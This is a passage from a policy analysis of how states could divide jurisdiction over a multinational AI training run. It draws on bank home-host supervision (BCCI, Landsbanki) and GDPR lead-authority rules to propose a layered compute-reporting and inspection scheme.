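| The operator hands administration to an affiliate in F | Same | Changes if administrator access decides | Same | Same | Low |
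| The servers in B move to another country | Changes | Same | Same | Same, unless they move to the United States | High for the chips, much lower for the job |
| The developer never releases the model | Same | Same | Changes if the duty depends on supply | Same | Lost sales, or nothing |

The developer's ultimate parent would have to move to escape the American rule. That may require a shareholder vote, a tax payment and perhaps its government's consent, but the engineers and chips can stay where they are. A would lose its claim based on the company's nationality, though it could still regulate the staff who work in its territory.

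Handing over administration is the easiest of the four changes, because it takes little more than a contract and new passwords. It is also hard to detect from outside, and D's regulator might find out only when it asked for the records and the operator replied that its affiliate in F had them. A law that treats the whole corporate group as one operator would still place that operator in D.

Moving the servers is expensive. If the 20,000 chips in B were out of use for 30 days, the lost computing time would be worth about $14.4 million at $1 per chip-hour. But the developer could move only the job, copying the saved state over a fast connection within hours and continuing on rented chips elsewhere. The difficulty would be finding another 20,000 available chips.

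A commercial developer loses sales by keeping the model private, but a company that only wanted it for its own researchers loses nothing.

### When two states give conflicting orders

Several states may have a claim to jurisdiction over the same training run, so one company can receive conflicting orders. Heim and colleagues warned that a provider with data centres in many countries may face local requirements that contradict those of its home state.

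Suppose B is an EU member, D is the United States and A is China. D orders the operator to hand over its records from B, including the names and IP addresses of the engineers who logged in. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *EDPB Publishes Guidelines on Data Requests from Third Country Authorities* explains that, under Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a foreign authority's demand for personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty.

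Under Article 48, the operator may still send the data if it has both a legal basis for processing them and a separate ground for transferring them abroad. Taylor Wessing's *Article 48 GDPR* (2025) recommends that a company refer the foreign authority to the company's own national authority when there is no international agreement to rely on. D would then ask B's authorities to collect the records under B's law, which could take longer than the 120-day run.

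The GDPR protects information about people, so its conflict with compute reporting is smaller than it looks. Chip counts, hours of use, measured compute and company names are not usually personal data. The operator could send D the figures without the engineers' names, but it would have more trouble with the names of beneficial owners.

China's restriction is broader because it covers training logs and code as well as personal data. Article 36 of its Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. It is less clear whether a routine report to a foreign regulator would count as disclosure to such a body. If the developer keeps its logs in A, it may be unable to answer D without A's approval. The operator's records in B and C are stored outside China, so they could be the only evidence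 D can get.

Heim and colleagues point out that if confidential computing hides the customer's code from the operator, no government can compel the operator to hand it over. But B's inspectors could not get the code from the operator either.

Orders to stop a run can conflict too. D might order the operator to suspend the job while B orders it to honour the customer's contract. Until the two states agree, the operator could obey the order whose effects are easier to reverse. A paused run can continue from its saved state, but nobody can take back a disclosed trade secret or restore weights after deleting every copy. However, a mistaken one-week suspension of all 40,000 chips would waste about $6.7 million of computing time at $1 per chip-hour, so whoever orders a suspension should have to justify it quickly.

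No such rule binds D and B today. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would have to negotiate its claims over American operators with the countries that host their data centres. Governments have already had to divide authority over banks and companies that handle personal data, so there is a record of how their methods have worked.

### Home and host supervision of banks

In 1975 the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from different countries, first agreed how to divide responsibility for supervising international banks. The revised version, *Principles for the Supervision of Banks' Foreign Establishments* (1983), is known as the Concordat and is a set of recommendations rather than a treaty. It starts from the principles that no foreign banking establishment should escape supervision and that the supervision should be adequate.

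Which authority takes the lead depends on the legal form of the foreign business and the kind of risk. A branch is legally part of the parent bank, whereas a subsidiary is a separate company. Solvency means having enough assets to cover debts, and liquidity means being able to pay them when they are due.

| | Who supervises solvency | Who supervises liquidity |
|---|---|---|
| Branch | Mainly the home authority | Mainly the host |
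| Subsidiary | Home and host jointly | Mainly the host |
| Joint venture | Normally the country of incorporation | Mainly the country of incorporation |

The home authority also supervises the banking group on a consolidated basis, looking at its worldwide business as a whole. If the host's supervision is inadequate, the home authority should extend its own as far as practicable or discourage the bank from continuing to operate in the host country. If the home authority's supervision is inadequate, the host should discourage the bank from operating, forbid it if the law allows, or impose conditions.

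In the worked example, D would oversee the operator's sites in B and C together, while each host would keep its powers over the local site. If the operator ran its site in B through a subsidiary, B would take on more of the responsibility. A would oversee the developer's runs in the same way. The analogy with banking is limited because the host's depositors may lose money when a foreign bank fails, which gives the host a strong reason to supervise it. Harm from a model trained in B may occur elsewhere, so B may have less reason to supervise the training.

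The collapse of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) in 1991 exposed a weakness in choosing the lead supervisor by place of incorporation. The Independent reported that BCCI's owners controlled it from Abu Dhabi, while its legal home was in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands and much of its management was in London. Lord Justice Bingham, who investigated for the British government, found that the Bank of England had relied for too long on Luxembourg to lead BCCI's supervision. According to the government's summary in Hansard (1992), he considered it most important to outlaw group structures that prevent supervisors from seeing how a bank conducts its business.

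A year after the collapse, the Basel Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) tightened the arrangement. A bank now needs consent from both home and host authorities before it opens abroad. The home authority must be capable of consolidated supervision, and the two authorities should first agree that each can gather information from its own banks' establishments in the other's country. If the usual division is unsuitable because of where managers work, either authority should start talks on who is best placed to lead, and an authority that does nothing accepts the usual division.

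A host can still admit a bank whose home supervision falls short, but it must then take responsibility for supervising the local business. Under an equivalent rule for compute, if D could not obtain the operator's records from all its sites, B would have to either refuse a new data centre or agree to do D's part of the checking for the site in B.

These standards did not prevent the failure of the Icelandic bank Landsbanki in October 2008. Its British branch had about £4.5 billion in retail deposits, raised online under the name Icesave. European rules entitled a bank approved in its home state to open branches in other member states. The Financial Services Authority's *Turner Review*, a British report on the financial crisis, explains that Iceland supervised the bank's solvency and overall liquidity, while Britain had only limited powers over local liquidity. Iceland could not immediately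 pay what its deposit insurance scheme owed, so the British government and Britain's compensation scheme met the initial cost of protecting depositors.

Landsbanki's case suggests that a home state can have formal responsibility without the staff or money to meet it. D could be in the same position if it were a small country with one very large operator. Adair Turner, who chaired the Financial Services Authority, responded by proposing more powers for hosts. City AM's *Turner* reports that he wanted hosts to receive all supervisory information about a foreign banking group and to be able to restrict its branches if the home regulator did not deal with weaknesses.

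Giving the host more power is not a complete answer, because even a host with full legal powers has to notice a problem and act on it. In *Do not depend on Otherland to apply the rules*, the economist John Kay compares Landsbanki with Kaupthing, another Icelandic bank that failed in the same crisis. Kaupthing owned a British subsidiary, which Britain licensed and regulated. Kay concludes that both systems failed.

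### The lead authority under the GDPR

Under the GDPR, a company's lead authority depends on where the company makes its decisions. When a company processes personal data across several EU countries, Article 56 gives the lead to the authority in the country of its main establishment. This is normally its central administration in the EU, unless another EU office decides why and how the data is processed and has the power to carry out those decisions. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority and may have to deal with each national authority separately.

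The other authorities concerned receive the lead authority's draft decision and have four weeks to object. If the lead authority does not accept a serious objection, the European Data Protection Board, in which the national authorities sit, decides the dispute. In an emergency, any authority concerned can take provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months.

This method concentrates work in countries that attract company headquarters. Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so its Data Protection Commission leads many of the most important cases. In December 2018, it began investigating how clearly WhatsApp explained its use of personal data, and it later proposed a fine of €30–50 million. After other authorities objected and the Board required a reassessment, Ireland fined WhatsApp €225 million in September 2021.

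The other authorities' objections led to a much higher fine, so the check on the lead authority worked. But the case took almost three years, and a training run can finish in four months. For training compute, the emergency power may therefore matter more than the ordinary procedure. A three-month suspension would badly delay the model in the example even if the authorities never reached a final decision.

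Adapted to training, this method would give A the lead if the developer decides there what to train and how. Registering a subsidiary in another country would not change the lead unless the people with authority over the run also moved. B and C could still suspend work on their territory, and could object if A excused its own developer. But they would need another body to settle the dispute, and states outside the EU have no equivalent of the European Data Protection Board.

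### A layered arrangement

A reporting scheme could combine these methods by giving each company and state the task that it is best placed to do:

1. The developer registers the whole run with A before training begins. It states the planned compute, the model and every site, and obtains an identifier for the run.
2. The operator reports chip-hours and measured compute in B and C under the same identifier.
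3. B and C inspect their sites, compare the machines with the reports and suspend the job if they find a serious discrepancy.
4. If a host does not act within a fixed time, D orders the operator to stop supplying chips for the run and A orders the developer to stop training.

Published proposals already contain much of this. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) describes a regime in which developers would notify the government of planned frontier runs. Auditors would receive anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres, and inspectors may later check whether the machines match those reports. A new international agency would monitor the companies and facilities. Heim and colleagues likewise want to use operators' records to check what developers report.

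The fourth step, with its fixed time limit, does not come directly from either proposal. It adapts the Concordat's rule that a home authority should extend its supervision when the host's is inadequate. The division of the other steps between A, B, C and D is also inferred from the banking and data-protection models. Belfield's domestic rules would cover both training on a government's territory and training by companies headquartered there, so A, B and C could each apply them in the example.

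Belfield also mentions a technique that would make inspections easier. An auditor sends a calculation to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that does not return the result in time may be busy with an undeclared run. If 2,000 of the 20,000 chips in B were in use while their owner declared them idle, testing 50 chips at random would miss all 2,000 only about 0.5% of the time. The test would not show what the chips were computing, so inspectors would still have to follow up to distinguish a secret training run from any other undeclared use.

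The arrangement is only useful if it works when someone lies or refuses to cooperate:

| What goes wrong | What can still reveal the run | Who can still act | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer understates utilisation | Operator's measurements | All four states | Actual use, if the operator cannot read the chips' counters |
| Developer does not register | Operator's report of a large unregistered rental | B, C and D | Who stands behind the reseller |
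| Operator and developer collude | Inspections and whistleblowers | B and C | What the chips computed before the inspection |
| A protects its developer | Operator's reports and inspections | B, C and D | The data, purpose and any training elsewhere |
| B refuses to inspect | Developer's and operator's reports | D and A, and C for its half | Whether the reports from B are true |

It fails if A, B, C and D all want the run to go ahead or if none of them has joined the scheme. Other governments would then have to rely on trade measures, such as refusing to supply chips, or on a treaty that at least one of the four had accepted.

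It can also fail by being too slow. At the example's speed, the developer performs about 9.6 × 10^24 operations a week. If B had two weeks to respond and D took another two weeks to step in, the developer would perform about 3.8 × 10^25 operations in those four weeks, almost a quarter of the run. D would therefore need to prepare an order before B's deadline passed.

D's order would have to take effect without D sending officials to B. The operator's management can suspend an account from its head office, but B might object to a foreign government stopping work on its territory. The banking standards suggest settling this in advance. B could make its consent to the data centre conditional on an agreement that specifies which records D can see, when D may order a suspension and how long B has to respond first.

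### The case for one responsible party

The main argument against layers is that they may leave nobody feeling responsible for the result. The operator can assume the developer has reported the run correctly, and the host can assume A has checked the developer. The BCCI case gives this objection some support. Bingham found poor communication among the bank's supervisors, auditors and shareholders, and The Independent called the regulatory split between Luxembourg and London dreadful.

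With a single responsible party, a regulator knows whom to ask and whom to punish. Fewer companies and governments see trade secrets, and a developer has only one set of instructions to follow. Two states are also less likely to make incompatible demands. The developer is the natural choice if the purpose is to obtain a complete report, and the operator if it is to stop the run.

The history of BCCI is not clear evidence for a single authority, though, because part of the Bank of England's mistake was letting Luxembourg lead for so long. Landsbanki had a clear lead supervisor in Iceland, but that left Britain with little power to protect itself. In both cases, the supervisor that others relied on could not do the job alone.

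The same problem arises if only the developer reports, because its regulator has no second figure to compare with the developer's. Making the developer solely responsible for the report's completeness would not prevent this unless the operator also had to provide evidence. The law could combine these duties, and make clear what each company is liable for, by punishing the developer for an incomplete report and the operator only for false or missing usage records.

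Cost is a weaker objection for very large runs than for ordinary cloud use. BIS's estimate for its September 2024 proposal came to about 333 hours of work a year for each company. At $300 an hour, that would be about $100,000, or less than 0.1% of the $115 million it would cost to rent the example's chips at $1 per chip-hour. This is only a rough guide because the layered scheme would impose different duties, and inspections would add to the cost.

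When the operator and developer belong to the same group, placing a single duty on the parent company would lose little information, provided the host state's inspectors had their own access to the machines.
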